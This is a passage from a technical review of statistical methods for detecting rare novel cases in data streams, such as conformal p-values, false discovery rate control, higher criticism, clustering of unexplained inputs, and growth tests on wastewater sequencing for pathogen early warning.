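Here π is the share of anomalies. With batches of 1,000 and π = 0.0001, α′ is 1%, so a single alert again needs a p-value of 0.00001 and a reference set of 99,999.

Another method fills the gaps between ranks with random numbers. An input that outscores all 999 reference inputs gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.001 instead of exactly 0.001. Deng and Fu prove that this keeps the false discovery rate under control if the random numbers are independent of the scores, and it can produce alerts where the ordinary procedure can't. But giving the smaller random numbers to the higher-scoring inputs breaks the guarantee.

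Random numbers also can't supply missing information. In the running example, about 1,000 normal inputs a day would outscore all 999 reference inputs. The relevant cases would be mixed in with them, and which ones raised alerts would depend on chance. Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation generally can't replace a larger reference set. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, prove that the difficulty is inherent in the problem. They show a boundary between cases that a procedure with only a reference sample can solve and cases that it can't, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's performance follows that boundary.

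### Why one reference set can serve every input

The original proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumed independent p-values. Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same reference set. If that set contains too few high scores, every new input gets a p-value that is too small. Bates and colleagues calculate that the correlation between the p-values of two normal inputs is 1/(n + 2), where n is the size of the reference set. This correlation is tiny when the set is large, but it affects every pair.

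The procedure still works because the dependence between the p-values is always positive, meaning that a larger p-value for one normal input never makes large p-values for the others less likely. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that this condition is enough.

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2026), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates explain why the condition holds. They add one normal input to the reference set. The ranks of the other inputs in this enlarged set contain no information about which member is the newcomer, so they are independent of the newcomer's p-value. When the newcomer is removed, every input that scored no higher than it loses one from its count, which slightly lowers that input's p-value. A larger p-value for the newcomer means a lower score, so fewer inputs lose a count. The other p-values can therefore only stay the same or rise as the newcomer's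 p-value rises.

Modified p-values can lose this property. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) gives more weight to reference inputs that resemble the new one, and needs an extra calibration step to restore control. Weighted p-values, which correct for a known difference between the reference set and the stream, can push the false discovery rate slightly above the permitted level. *Almost Controlled* (2026) constructs an example where the rate for a 10% target is about 0.1 + 0.188/√n with n reference inputs, which is 11.9% for 100 inputs and 10.2% for 10,000.

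### An average guarantee and a bound on the actual share

The false discovery rate is an average over possible reference sets and streams, but a team usually has one reference set and uses it every day. Suppose the team raises an alert whenever an input scores higher than all 99,999 reference inputs. Averaged over possible reference sets, this produces about 10 false alerts a day. But the threshold depends on a single extreme reference input. A formula that Bates and colleagues use implies that about one reference set in 20 would produce 30 or more false alerts a day.

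Bates and colleagues propose raising the p-values enough to make them valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference inputs, the smallest p-value then rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046. Reaching 0.00001 in the running example would require about 460,000 reference inputs.

The share of false alerts also varies from day to day. On a day with no relevant cases, every alert is false. A procedure with a 10% false discovery rate may therefore raise false alerts on one such day in ten and no alerts on the other nine.

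Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the actual share of false alerts with a chosen probability. The p-values of normal inputs depend only on how reference and test scores rank against each other, so their joint distribution is the same for every data set and every score. Song and colleagues simulate this distribution many times by drawing random numbers in place of scores, then construct a curve that limits the number of normal inputs below every possible p-value threshold at once. Dividing the limit at the threshold used by the number of alerts gives the bound.

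For one fixed threshold, a team can do the calculation by hand. If an input raises an alert only when it outscores all 99,999 reference inputs, the running example has 10 expected false alerts and, with 90% confidence, no more than 24. A team with 100 alerts could then say, with the same confidence, that at least 76 are correct. A bound that holds at every threshold would usually be somewhat looser.

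In a simulation with 1,000 reference inputs and 1,000 test inputs, a tenth of them outliers, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. In a test on real drug data, the bound held in 92 of 100 runs.

The bound also lets people choose the threshold after seeing the results, which the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't allow. Song and colleagues simulated an analyst who starts at a permitted false discovery rate of 5% and raises it in steps of 5 points until the procedure selects at least 5% of the candidates. The actual share of false selections was higher than the final permitted rate but stayed below the new bound. However, the bound can greatly overstate that share at any single threshold.

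### Deciding on one input at a time

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs the whole batch before it can raise any alert. Online methods decide on each input as it arrives by spending an error allowance. Input t gets its own limit α_t and raises an alert if its p-value is at most α_t. LORD++, a widely used method from 2017, keeps

$$\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j}{\max(1,\ \text{alerts so far})} \le \alpha$$

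Every test spends some of the allowance, and every alert earns more. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, give the limits as

$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t s_0 + (\alpha - s_0)\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\sum_{j\ge2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

where s_0 is the starting allowance, τ_j is the time of the j-th alert, and terms for alerts that haven't happened yet are left out. The numbers γ_1, γ_2 and so on never increase and add up to one, so they spread each allowance over the tests that follow.

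Long runs without alerts use up the allowance. The starting allowance in the running example is at most 0.1, which is enough for at most 10,000 tests at a limit of 0.00001. With 99,999 reference inputs, no p-value can be lower than that limit, so if none of those tests raises an alert, no later input can raise one, however unusual it is. On average, 10,000 inputs contain one relevant case, but there is a 37% chance that they contain none. Even a detector that recognised every relevant case would have about a one-in-three chance of raising no alert in that period, and it could never raise one afterwards. Researchers call this "alpha-death".

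SAFFRON, a successor to LORD++, saves allowance by estimating how many of the tested inputs are normal. This helps when many inputs are anomalies, but it saves almost nothing when 9,999 in 10,000 are normal.

Lu and colleagues add feedback from reviewers. Once a reviewer confirms that an input was a real discovery, the method returns the allowance it used to test that input, because the test could not have produced a false alert. The feedback can cover every input or only those that raised alerts, and it can arrive late. Lu and colleagues report large gains in recall in simulations and on real data. In a stream like the running example, however, the amount returned would be negligible. If each test uses an allowance of 0.00001, the day's tests use 10 in total, and confirming all 100 relevant cases would return 0.001. Feedback could help more through another part of the method, which uses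 confirmed discoveries to choose the best of several scores.

*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) also uses feedback, and its method is designed to limit errors in the actual run as well as on average. In an illustration with 20 CIFAR-10 images, the method made eight discoveries, one of them false, while LORD++, SAFFRON and a version of LORD with feedback made none. At least seven of the 20 images were real discoveries, so the illustration gives little idea of how the method would perform when real discoveries are rare.

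### E-values

Online methods based on p-values also have trouble with inputs that depend on one another, such as consecutive readings from a sensor. E-values need weaker assumptions. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 for a normal input, whatever happened before. A normal input has at most a 1% chance of producing an e-value of 100 or more, so a large e-value is strong evidence of novelty. WARDEN uses an e-value to guard its memory bank.

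Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, use e-values in an online method called e-LORD. It raises an alert when an input's e-value is at least 1/α_t and keeps

$$\sum_{j\le t}\frac{\alpha_j}{R_{j-1}+1} \le \alpha$$

where R_{j−1} is the number of alerts before input j. Alerts don't add to the allowance, but they make later tests cheaper.

Zhang and colleagues tested e-LORD on the number of taxi passengers in New York in each half hour from July 2014 to January 2015. This period included five known disruptions, such as a snowstorm and the city's marathon. With a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, e-LORD flagged 47 points, of which 8.5% were outside the known disruptions. An earlier e-value method, e-LOND, flagged 33 points, of which 6.1% were outside them.

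The weaker assumptions can require a very large reference set. At a limit of 0.00001, an input needs an e-value of 100,000. With WARDEN's formula for converting p-values, this requires a p-value of about 0.0000002, and therefore a reference set of about 4.6 million. E-values calculated from a model of normal and novel inputs avoid this requirement, but their guarantee depends on the model. *Full conformal novelty detection* (2025) builds e-values from the whole reference set instead of reserving part of it for training, and reports high recall with limited reference data. One of its tests separated malicious from regular prompts to a language model.

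E-values don't prevent alpha-death either. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer versions with a decaying memory, in which older alerts count for less, so the guarantee mainly concerns recent ones. In their formula, the remaining allowance still shrinks with every test, so the decay probably eases the problem without removing it.

### When the reference set contains outliers

All these guarantees assume that the reference set contains no outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied what happens when it contains some. These outliers usually have high scores, so they take the top ranks and raise the p-values of new inputs. The test therefore becomes too cautious and misses outliers.

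With n_0 normal inputs and n_1 outliers in the reference set, the false-positive rate at a p-value limit of α is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1 - \alpha - F\big)$$

where F is the expected share of the reference outliers that score at or below the alert threshold. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference inputs are outliers, α is 1%, and five of the 30 score above the threshold. F is then 25/30, and the false-positive rate is at most about 0.5%, half of what the user allowed.

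The test can become invalid if F is larger than 1 − α, meaning that the outliers in the reference set score above the threshold less often than the set as a whole. A poor detector could cause this, as could an attacker who plants ordinary-looking outliers. The effect is small when the reference set contains few outliers. If all 30 outliers scored below the threshold, the limit would rise only from 1% to 1.03%, but if 900 of the 1,000 points in the set were low-scoring outliers, it would rise to almost 10%.

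Bashari and colleagues tested several remedies with CIFAR-10 photographs as normal inputs and six other image collections as outliers. The table shows averages for a permitted false-positive rate of 1%. Recall is given relative to the recall obtained with the contaminated reference set unchanged.

| Reference set | False-positive rate at 1% / 3% / 5% contamination | Relative recall at 1% / 3% / 5% contamination |
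|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, unchanged | 0.8% / 0.5% / 0.4% | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Perfectly clean | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.9% | 1.17 / 1.55 / 1.96 |
| Highest scores removed without labels | 1.7% / 2.7% / 3.6% | 1.66 / 2.79 / 4.16 |
| Outliers removed after labelling the 50 highest scores | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.8% | 1.17 / 1.52 / 1.79 |

Removing the highest scores without checking them also removes unusual normal inputs, so similar inputs in the stream raise false alerts. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring reference inputs and removing only the real outliers recovered most of the lost recall. At 5% contamination, recall rose by 79%, compared with 96% for a perfectly clean set. Labelling 50 random inputs instead to build a small clean set was useless here, because 50 reference inputs can't give a p-value below about 2%.

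Even very light contamination can cause trouble when relevant cases are rare. If a team drew 99,999 reference inputs at random from the stream in the running example, about 10 would be relevant novel cases. A new relevant case would have to outscore all 10. If all 11 came from the same source and scored higher than everything else, its chance of doing so would be only about one in 11. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring reference inputs would probably find these 10 and fix the problem. The method's theory doesn't cover that many labels, since it allows at most α(n + 1), which is one at a p-value limit of 0.00001. In an experiment on the shuttle data, however, Bashari and colleagues used more labels than the theory allows, and false positives stayed within the permitted rate.

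### What counts as a false discovery

In all these methods, a false discovery is an alert on an input drawn from the reference distribution. An alert on any other input counts as correct, whether or not anyone wants to see it.

This makes the guarantee almost worthless if the reference set contains only known cases and the noise is foreign. In the earlier illustration, noise scores are widely spread and the detector flags 80% of the noise. At a permitted rate of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would raise about 744,000 alerts a day. About 7,400 would be known cases, so the false discovery rate would be only 1%. But of the discoveries counted as correct, 736,000 would be noise and only 97 would be relevant.

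The reference set should include noise, so that alerts on familiar noise count as false and the limit applies to them. It should also contain the same proportion of noise as the stream. If noise made up half of the reference set but 90% of the stream, and nearly all the highest-scoring normal inputs were noise, there would be about 1.8 times as many false alerts as expected at a given p-value limit. A random sample of the stream has the right proportions, and the few relevant inputs in it can be found by labelling those with the highest scores, then removed.

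Including noise makes the guarantee meaningful, but it doesn't improve the ranking. In the same illustration, an input would need a score of about 17 to reach a p-value of 0.00001, because the noise scores are so spread out. Relevant novel cases score 3.29 on average, so the procedure would almost never flag one. The team would also need a better score, such as one from a classifier trained to recognise the noise.

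New kinds of noise remain a problem even with a good score. Suppose the camera fault from the earlier example, which affects 1% of inputs, produces images that score higher than the whole reference set. All 10,000 faulty images raise alerts and count as correct discoveries. Because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows more false alerts when there are more alerts in total, they also raise the p-value limit from 0.00001 to about 0.001, which adds about 1,100 alerts on familiar noise and known cases. Reviewers would get more than 11,000 alerts, of which at most 100 would be relevant, even though the false discovery rate stayed within 10%. In LORD++, each alert on a faulty image would likewise raise the limit for later tests.

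Once reviewers recognise the fault, they can add examples of it to the reference set. About 1,000 examples in a set of 100,000 would match the fault's share of the stream. The procedure would then treat the fault as normal, but it would also be less likely to flag a relevant novel case that scored no higher than the faulty images.

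## Combining weak evidence from many inputs

Judging each input by its own score will miss relevant novel cases that score no higher than the most extreme noise. A hundred such cases may still change the stream as a whole, by adding more high scores to the day's total than noise alone would produce or by forming a tight group among the inputs that fit no known class.

### Higher criticism

The statistician John Tukey taught the idea with a story, which Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, retell. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the excess in standard deviations and called the result higher criticism:

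$$\text{HC}_{0.05} = \sqrt{N}\;\frac{(\text{share of tests significant at 5\%}) - 0.05}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}}$$

The psychologist's value is −0.43. Tukey suggested that a value of 2 or more would indicate that some of the tests reflect real effects, even if nobody can say which ones.

A fixed level of 5% suits rare cases badly. In the running example, about 50,000 noise inputs and known cases have p-values below 0.05, and that number varies by about 218 from day to day. The 100 relevant novel cases can't stand out against it. Donoho and Jin therefore try every level and keep the largest excess. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the statistic is

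$$\text{HC}^* = \max_{1 \le i \le \alpha_0 N} \sqrt{N}\;\frac{i/N - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

Here i/N is the share of inputs with a p-value of at most p_(i), and p_(i) is the expected share if every input is normal. The constant α₀, often 1/2, limits the search to the smaller p-values.

Because the statistic is a maximum over many levels, a limit of 2 is too low. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) repeatedly simulated 125,000 tests of pure noise. The statistic exceeded 4.75 in 5% of the runs and 31 in 0.1% of them. The smallest one or two p-values cause most of these extremes, so Donoho and Jin often recommend a version that ignores p-values below 1/N. The corresponding limits for this version are 3.3 and 5.0, and they hardly change with the number of tests. A team that runs this version once a day and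 accepts a false alarm every 1,000 days would use a limit of about 5.

### How weak the cases can be

The theory assumes that normal inputs have scores from a standard normal distribution and that a share ε of the inputs has scores with a higher mean, μ. It describes rarity and strength by two exponents, β and r:

$$\varepsilon = N^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r \ln N}$$

As N grows, a test can tell such a mixture from pure noise almost without error if r is above the detection boundary:

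$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{for } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\ (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2 & \text{for } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

Below the boundary, every test fails, even the best test for known ε and μ. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without using either value.

In the running example, 100 cases among 1,000,000 inputs give ε = 0.0001, which is N to the power −2/3. So β is 2/3 and the boundary is at r = 1/6. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and the required shift is

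$$\mu = \sqrt{2 \times \tfrac16 \times 13.8} \approx 2.15$$

standard deviations. Pointing to the cases themselves requires r to be above β, which means a shift of about 4.29. At that strength, a threshold of 4.29 would flag about 50 relevant cases and only 9 others. Between 2.15 and 4.29, the theory allows a team to know that something new is in the stream without knowing which inputs it consists of.

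These limits hold for very large N. A million inputs is not large enough, because the theory drops factors that grow only slowly with N but still matter at this size. With a shift of 2.15, about 9 relevant cases would score above 3.5, along with 233 other inputs. The number of other inputs varies by about 15 from day to day, so nobody would notice the extra 9.

A shift of 3.29 is enough in practice. It corresponds to the detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, if all other inputs follow the standard normal distribution. About 11 relevant cases would then score above 4.5, compared with the three or four other inputs that normally do. Higher criticism with a 5% limit would detect this on more than nine days in ten.

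A much simpler test, which uses only the day's highest score, would do almost as well here. An alarm set at a level that normal inputs reach on one day in 20 would succeed on nearly nine days in ten. In theory, this test needs a shift of 2.22 instead of 2.15, and the two tests have the same boundary when β is at least 3/4. Donoho and Jin found that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has the same boundary as the highest-score test.

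Higher criticism is more useful when the cases are weaker but more numerous. In one simulation, Donoho and Jin shifted 1,000 of a million scores by 2, and the statistic was clearly higher than for pure noise. About 67 of the shifted scores exceed 3.5, which is more than four times the usual variation of 15 in the number of noise scores above that level. A test using only the highest score would detect the shifted cases well under half of the time. But the team couldn't identify the individual cases, because a threshold of 4.5 would flag six of the 1,000 along with three or four noise inputs.

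### What higher criticism assumes

The calculations require independent inputs and a known noise distribution. A small error in that distribution can produce a false alarm. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1.02 instead of 1, about 300 noise inputs would score above 3.5 instead of 233. Adding 1,000 real cases with a shift of 2 would produce the same excess.

A reference set can replace the assumed distribution, but it has to be large. Among 100,000 normal inputs, about 23 score above 3.5, give or take 5. Scaling that count up to a million inputs increases the uncertainty to 48, three times the daily variation that the test has to account for.

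Donoho and Jin faced an uncertain noise distribution when they compared the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. The test scores of unaffected genes often don't follow the textbook distribution in such data, so they first rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The higher criticism statistic was then 6.1. A value that high has a probability of about 0.00005 under simulated normal noise, but about 0.01 when the noise is created by shuffling each gene's measurements among the patients. Either probability suggests a real difference between the two types. But if a test that runs every day raised an alarm at 6.1, it would give a false alarm about every 55 years under the first probability and every 100 days under the second.

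Dependence between inputs has a similar effect. If noise arrives in bursts of ten nearly identical inputs, the standard deviation of the number of inputs above any threshold is about three times as large, so an excess that would be four standard deviations if the inputs were independent is little more than one.

Higher criticism also can't make up for a poor score. With the widely spread noise described earlier, the number of noise inputs above 3.29 would vary by several hundred from day to day, enough to hide the 50 relevant cases.

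### Holding unexplained inputs until they form a group

Higher criticism uses only the scores, so it treats 67 photographs of the same unknown animal like 67 unrelated oddities. Several methods for data streams use how similar the inputs are to each other. They put inputs that fit no known class into a buffer and declare a new class only when some of them lie close together and far from everything known.

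ECSMiner, from 2010, does this with a measure called q-NSC. For a buffered input x, it computes

$$\text{q-NSC}(x) = \frac{D_{\text{known}}(x) - D_{\text{buffer}}(x)}{\max\big(D_{\text{known}}(x),\, D_{\text{buffer}}(x)\big)}$$

D_buffer is the average distance to the q nearest inputs in the buffer, and D_known is the average distance to the q nearest examples of the closest known class. An input at distance 2 from its buffered neighbours and 8 from the known class gets a score of (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A negative score means the input is closer to a known class. ECSMiner declares a new class when enough buffered inputs have positive scores.

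MINAS, from 2016, groups the buffered examples into clusters and measures how far each cluster's centre is from the centres of the known clusters. If the distance is above a threshold, MINAS treats the cluster as a new class.

*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) compared both with a new method, OWADD, which doesn't group inputs. OWADD flags an input if an autoencoder's reconstruction error for it would be improbable among the errors from the start of the stream. The synthetic streams had 40,000 inputs, each described by 50 numbers. They began with two known classes, and in the tests below five new classes appeared later. The methods learned from the first 200 inputs and weren't updated after that. The "separation" setting controls how far apart the classes lie.

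| Method | Novel inputs flagged at separation 1 / 2 / 3 | Known inputs flagged at separation 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 47% / 93% / 100% | 27% / 34% / 31% |
| MINAS | 6% / 33% / 80% | 3% / 3% / 3% |
| OWADD | 42% / 73% / 92% | 19% / 18% / 16% |

Komorniczak ranked the methods by balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on known inputs and its accuracy on novel ones. OWADD and ECSMiner scored best overall, but the order can change when novel inputs are rare. At separation 2, ECSMiner was 2.8 times as likely to flag a novel input as a known one, while MINAS was about 10 times as likely. If one input in 10,000 were novel, about one in 3,600 of ECSMiner's alerts would be correct, compared with about one in 970 of MINAS's.

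Novel inputs made up 20% of these streams, 2,000 times their share in the running example. Komorniczak used shares as low as 5% only in a separate test of methods that look for a change in the stream as a whole. In that test, new classes were harder to notice when their share was smaller. The streams also contained no noise in the sense used here, since every input belonged to a known class or a new one.

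Foreign noise would fill the buffer. Suppose, as before, that the detector flags 80% of the noise, so that one unexplained input in 7,600 is relevant. MINAS used a window of 1,000 inputs in Komorniczak's test. A buffer of that size would contain 0.13 relevant cases on average, and collecting ten relevant cases would take a buffer of about 76,000 inputs. The chain of filters described earlier would reduce this to about 4,850. Memory can also be a problem, because these methods must store the full description of every buffered input, while OWADD stores only each input's reconstruction error.

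### Looking for an excess over a reference sample

A dense group in the buffer may be a common kind of noise. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, avoid this problem by comparing a whole sample of new inputs with an anomaly-free reference sample. Classification without labels also compares two samples, but this method, called SPARKER, uses a far less flexible model. It describes the density of the new data as

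$$n_{\text{data}}(x) = n_{\text{reference}}(x)\, e^{f(x)}$$

The function f is positive where the new sample has more inputs than expected, negative where it has fewer and zero where the two agree. Familiar noise therefore gets an f of zero, however odd it looks, if it is equally common in both samples. SPARKER builds f from a handful of Gaussian bumps, usually five, and fits their positions and heights by minimising

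$$L = w\sum_{\text{reference}} \big(e^{f(x)}-1\big) - \sum_{\text{data}} f(x)$$

where w corrects for the different sizes of the samples. The second term rewards a high f on the new inputs, and the first penalises a high f wherever reference inputs also occur.

The model uses so few bumps because a more flexible model can fit more chance clusters, so a real group needs a larger effect to be distinguishable from chance. The bumps also compete, which pushes them apart and keeps them from all settling on the same group. During training, they start wide, so that distant groups can attract them, and gradually narrow until they can separate a small group from its surroundings.

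To get a p-value, the researchers repeat the whole fit on samples without anomalies and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. Their comparisons with other methods used 300 such samples, which is plenty for a 5% false-positive rate but can't give a p-value below 1/301.

In one test, the new sample was ImageNet photographs with a few pictures of striped textures mixed in. When the striped pictures made up 1% of the sample, SPARKER detected an anomaly in 46% of trials, while methods designed for out-of-distribution inputs did so in fewer than 20%. In another test, Grosso and colleagues hid lines written by a language model among real lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*. With 50 generated lines in 1,000, SPARKER detected an anomaly in almost every trial, at least five times as often as the other methods.

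SPARKER can then show which inputs caused the alarm. In the photograph test, a threshold on f selected 92.5% of the striped textures and 1.1% of the other images. If striped textures made up 1% of the sample, they would be a little under half of the selected images. Some of the false selections were ordinary photographs that contained stripes. In the Dante test, many of the selected lines began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a phrase that the language model often used but that never occurs in the poem.

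All these anomalies were much more common than one in 10,000. By the same reasoning as for classification without labels, the running example would need about 260 days of data for its relevant cases to stand out as much as the 50 false lines did. The comparison is rough because a group concentrated in a small region needs less data than one that is spread out.

### Recurring patterns and one-off artefacts

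In a continuous recording, such as a heart trace, the members of a group occur at different times. A rare type of heartbeat returns with much the same shape, while a loose electrode produces a different disturbance each time. Yehya, Benbakoura and colleagues (2026), in *RoseCDL*, use this difference. They model a recording as

$$x = d_a * z_a + d_b * z_b + n$$

where d_a is the shape of a common pattern, d_b is the shape of a rare one, and n contains artefacts. The vectors z_a and z_b record when each pattern occurs and how strongly, and the star stands for placing a copy of the pattern at each of those times.

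Convolutional dictionary learning, the technique behind RoseCDL, finds a set of shapes d_k and their occurrences z_k by minimising

$$\frac12\Big\|x - \sum_k d_k * z_k\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k \|z_k\|_1$$

The first term measures how badly the shapes rebuild the recording, and the second keeps the number of occurrences small. Artefacts are often large, so the ordinary form of the technique can reduce its error most by learning their shape instead of the common pattern.

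RoseCDL leaves out the parts of the recording that it rebuilds badly. It expects three levels of error: low for the common pattern, somewhat higher for the rare one and high for artefacts. At each training step, it ignores stretches whose error exceeds

$$\text{median} + 3.5 \times \frac{\text{MAD}}{0.6745}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their median. A few huge errors barely change either median, so they can't raise the limit and hide themselves. Once RoseCDL has learned the common pattern, a second run on the ignored stretches is meant to find the rare one. A shape that returns many times reduces the total error at every occurrence, whereas a shape fitted to one artefact helps only once. This reasoning fails for very large artefacts. Because the error is squared, a single artefact ten times as strong as the rare pattern counts as much as 100 occurrences of it, so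 the second run needs trimming too.

The main experiments test the first run. In one, Yehya and colleagues made images of text from the letters R, O, S and E and added a few Zs. Without trimming, the recovered letters got steadily worse as Zs became more common. With trimming, they stayed good until there were too many Zs to discard, then got sharply worse.

RoseCDL also detected anomalies well when they disturbed a repeating shape. On two sets of heart recordings, its area under the precision-recall curve was 53% and 43%, compared with 16% and 22% for the best of the other methods. On five data sets without such a pattern, it averaged 15%, and the best other method averaged 19%. One of the five contained heartbeats that had a normal shape but came at the wrong time. RoseCDL took 23 seconds on average, compared with at least half an hour for the deep-learning methods. Yehya and colleagues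 warn that it tends to flag many stretches, so it is better suited to discovering patterns than to precise scoring.

### Sequences that become more common in wastewater

A group can also reveal itself by growing. A new virus must spread to become a serious threat, so its share of the genetic material in sewage has to rise. The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium (2021), in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, proposed monitoring sewage and rivers for any sequence that does this:

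1. **Count short pieces.** Sequencing machines produce reads, which are short stretches of DNA or RNA. Software cuts them into overlapping pieces of about 30 to 40 letters, called k-mers, and counts each k-mer in every sample.
2. **Test for growth.** A statistical test checks whether a k-mer has begun to rise exponentially compared with stable reference genes.
3. **Assemble the result.** Software joins overlapping k-mers that are rising into longer sequences, which biologists can compare with known organisms.

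The method doesn't depend on how unusual a sequence looks. METAGENE-1's novelty score was nearly as high for human DNA as for random letters, but neither would trigger a growth test unless the same sequences kept becoming more common.

How early such a test can work depends on how much of a virus reaches the sample. SecureBio, the organisation that now runs the observatory, uses a measure called RA(1%), the share of reads that come from a pathogen when 1% of people are infected. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains how researchers estimate it by combining sequencing data with infection figures. If the share of reads rises in proportion to infections, the expected number of reads is

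$$\text{reads from the virus} = \text{total reads} \times \text{RA}(1\%) \times \text{percentage infected}$$

Suppose that RA(1%) is one in 100 million and that infections double every week. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, a typical sample in its network yields about a billion read pairs, each counted here as one read. When 0.1% of people are infected, a sample would contain one viral read on average. Starting that week, weekly samples would contain about 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 viral reads.

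After the fifth week, 16 of the 31 reads come from the latest sample. A sequence with a constant share would do this by chance about once in 11,000 times, so if the stream contained a billion steady sequences with similar counts, about 90,000 of them would look as if they were growing. After the sixth week, 32 of the 63 reads come from the latest sample. The probability of this happening by chance is about one in 2 billion, so the same billion sequences would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. By then, 3.2% of people are infected. Ten times as much sequencing would give the same evidence about three weeks earlier, when 0.32% are infected.

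Real wastewater is less regular than this. Colman and Kao (2023) note in *The impact of signal variability on epidemic growth rate estimation from wastewater* that measurements from small areas tend to vary a lot over short periods, even for a virus that laboratories know how to measure. Sequencing adds another difficulty because it measures shares instead of amounts. If bacteria that make up 90% of a sample fall to 80%, the combined share of everything else doubles from 10% to 20%, even if nothing else has grown. Reference genes help to correct for this if they are stable.

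### Current evidence on growth detection

*Evaluating Reference-Independent Pipelines for the Detection of Spreading Organisms in Metagenomic Datasets* (Popov, Panova and colleagues, May 2026) compared four ways to find a spreading organism without knowing its sequence. Each method compared separate data sets to find what had become more common. The tests used RNA from human nose and throat samples taken during the COVID-19 pandemic and a partly artificial data set containing unusual viruses.

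The most reliable method, based on how fully reads cover a genome, consistently recovered the whole SARS-CoV-2 genome. It produced few false candidates when there was little virus, but it needed 20 days of processor time for 2 billion reads. The k-mer method was about ten times faster but missed viruses at very low concentrations. A method that clusters similar sequences worked at moderate concentrations but broke genomes into fragments when data were sparse. The fourth method, which used a language model trained on viral sequences, flagged far too much.

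Viruses are easier to detect in nose and throat samples than in sewage, which mixes material from many people with large numbers of microbes. McLaren (2026), in *New preprint*, points out that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the viruses than on whom a programme samples. NAO's *Computational threat detection* still describes sensitivity and false positives as open questions for growth detection in wastewater. SecureBio currently uses its wastewater data to look for known pathogens and signs of genetic engineering.

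SecureBio (2026) reports that its network used such a search to detect a single case of measles in an area with more than a million people, but nobody knows how many cases it missed. Measles is also a much easier target, because a few matching reads can identify a known virus, whereas a growth test needs a series of rising counts.

*Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimates that a programme would typically need three runs a week on one of the largest sequencing machines to flag a pathogen shed like influenza A before about 2% of people have been infected. That estimate comes from a plan to flag engineered pathogens. Growth detection would presumably need more sequencing or more time.

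The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed that "red teams" secretly release known amounts of harmless foreign DNA or RNA into the water. If the teams released more each week, they could directly measure how soon a growth test flagged the added sequence and how many other sequences it flagged first.

### Delay, single cases and noise that forms groups

Every method that relies on a group of examples has to wait for enough of them to arrive. If a buffer needs ten examples of a new kind, collecting them takes about two and a half hours at 100 a day, but ten weeks at one a week. Processing adds more time. SecureBio has so far taken at least seven days from collecting a wastewater sample to notifying a local health partner, and hopes to cut this to five days and eventually three. If infections double every week, twice as many people are infected by the end of those seven days.

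These methods have little evidence to combine when a case never recurs. A wildlife camera may photograph an unknown species once, and a small star may flare once during a survey. Even 100 relevant cases a day won't form a cluster if each is of a different kind. Higher criticism can still detect them collectively, because it doesn't require them to resemble one another, but it shows only that there are too many high scores. A team that cares about single finds therefore still has to examine the highest-scoring inputs individually.

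New noise often forms clearer groups than relevant cases do. The camera fault from the earlier example produces 10,000 similar images a day, 100 times as many as all the relevant novel cases together. It would raise the higher criticism statistic and form a dense cluster in a buffer, and SPARKER would detect it as a clear excess. If the fault got worse, it would also pass a growth test. In sewage, harmless microbes can multiply for weeks after a change in the weather. SecureBio once found a mumps strain in sewage near an international airport that exactly matched a vaccine used outside the United States. It probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller.

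Grouping makes such mistakes quicker to correct. If software presents the faulty images as one cluster, a reviewer can open ten of them, recognise the fault and dismiss the rest. Twenty new clusters a day would then require 200 checks. However, a few relevant cases may end up in a cluster of similar noise, and the reviewer may dismiss them without seeing any of them.

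## Staged review and learning from expert feedback

Cases that never recur need individual review, but reviewers have time for only a tiny part of a large stream. Staged review saves their time by passing a fast filter's alerts to a slower, more accurate check. Feedback methods also save time, by updating the ranking after each judgement a reviewer makes.

### Two stages

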